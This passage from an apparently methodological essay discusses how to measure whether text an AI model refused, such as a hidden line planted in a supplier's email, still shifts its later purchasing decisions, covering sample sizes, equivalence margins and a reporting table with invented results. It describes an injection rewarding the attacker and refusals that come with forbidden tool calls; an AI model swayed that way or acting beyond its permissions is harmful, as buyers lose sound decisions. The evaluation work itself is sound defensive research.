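These figures assume that all runs are independent, but runs of the same request are not, because requests differ in how strongly a refusal affects them. For the same number of runs, new requests therefore narrow the interval much more than repeats do. In Jordan's experiment, the effect on Opus 5 had a standard deviation of 31.2 points between requests. With 60 requests, going from one run each to ten narrowed the 95% interval only from ±12.9 points to ±8.6. If another model's average effect were zero but varied just as much, an evaluator could show that it lies within 5 points of zero by running about 890 different requests once per condition. With ten runs per request,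 the evaluator would need about 400 requests, for a total of 4,000 runs per condition.

Running the same requests in both conditions also reduces the number of runs needed. That number then depends on how often the two outcomes differ, so it is much smaller than for unrelated runs if most requests have a predictable outcome. Across 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh calculated that this pairing reduces the required number of test items to about a quarter.

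Few researchers state an equivalence margin in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model is equivalent to the original, and none had stated one. Without a margin, readers can still work out which effects the data exclude. For Opus 4.8, an unrelated refusal changed compliance with Jordan's opinion questions by 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to 4.0. This excludes a change of 5 points in either direction. But the model agreed to only 3.3% of the questions when they were asked alone, so its compliance could not have fallen much. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls limits of this kind "exclusion bounds" and reserves "equivalence" for margins chosen beforehand. A researcher who saw the results first could pick a margin that they satisfy.

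### Which influence matters

One could object that measuring influence is pointless because any added word changes a model's probabilities. Niu and colleagues found that even a random word becomes more probable once it has appeared in the context. With enough runs, almost any text would have a statistically significant influence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that its own data include more than 11,000 pairs of trials, enough to make even a trivial effect significant.

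The objection applies to significance tests, but not to an evaluation that sets a limit in advance. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points as the smallest difference of interest because its groups of models differed by 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for 3 and 7 points. For refused text, the limit should depend on how much harm the later decision could do. Five points may be acceptable for a choice between two similar suppliers. For payments that can't be reversed, an increase in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.5% is only 0.4 points but means five times as many wrong payments.

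The limit should also depend on the direction of the change. In the supplier example, the evaluator might accept a drop of up to 15 points for a supplier whose own email contains the hidden line, since the line is evidence against that supplier. A rise of more than 3 points would fail, because it would reward the attack. The accuracy of the delivery dates in the summary shouldn't change by more than 3 points either way, because the hidden line is irrelevant to them. An equivalence test can use different limits for rises and drops.

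An experiment can help separate justified caution from unwanted effects. The evaluator keeps the hidden line but changes what it suggests about the supplier, for instance by adding a note from the buyer's IT department that a rival inserted the line without the supplier's knowledge. The neutral runs get a similar note about harmless text. If the assistant was responding to the supplier's dishonesty, the drop should disappear. Any remaining drop is probably unwanted, although a supplier whose email a rival can alter may have a security problem that a buyer should consider.

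Small effects can also add up. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* notes that its bounds apply to the number of steps tested and don't rule out a slow build-up over many more steps. An agent that reads a hundred emails a day could drift a long way even if each email's effect stays below the limit, so its evaluator should test a full day's work as well as single emails.

### A short table, and its cost

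Four measures would give readers much more information than a refusal rate. The last column continues the supplier example, with invented results for 1,000 runs per condition.

| Measure | What to report | Purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of runs in which the model itself declined, with provider blocks listed separately | 100%, no blocks |
| Shift in later behavior | Difference from neutral text with its 95% interval, the noise floor, and the limits set in advance | −12 pp (−16.3 to −7.7); two clean batches differed by 1.5 pp; limits −15 and +3 |
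| Tool-call mismatch | Share of refusals that came with a forbidden call | 0 of 1,000, so probably below 0.3% |
| Duration | Shift after several neutral turns and in a new session | −8 pp after five turns, −1 pp after twenty, 0 pp in a new session |

In this example, the estimated drop is within its limit, but the interval extends slightly beyond −15, so the evaluator can't yet say that the assistant passes.

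An evaluator should calculate the shift from all runs, including those in which the model didn't refuse, and can add a separate figure for the refusals. If several controls give different shifts, the table should include all of them.

Testing the refused text and five controls at 1,440 runs each takes 8,640 runs for one task on one model, not counting any test of how long an effect lasts. For long agent tasks, few developers would do that for every release. A smaller evaluation could start with only the refused text and neutral text. About 350 runs of each are enough to detect a change of ten percentage points from a baseline of 30%. If a shift appears, the evaluator adds the other controls and repeats the original comparison with fresh runs, since the first result may have been partly luck. A full equivalence test is worth running only to support a claim that refused text has no effect large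 enough to matter.

Developers who already run security tests can add some of these measures with less work because they have the attacked runs and need only clean ones. One batch of clean runs can serve as the control for every instruction planted in the same task. That batch should be larger than the others, because an unlucky result would distort every comparison. Measuring mismatch takes almost no extra work if the software already logs tool calls. Duration takes the most work, since each additional delay needs its own control runs. Two delays and a new session are probably enough for a routine test.

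Singh also recommends publishing the outcome of every test item. This adds very little to the cost, and it lets a reader who considers a 5-point margin too generous check the results against a 2-point margin.
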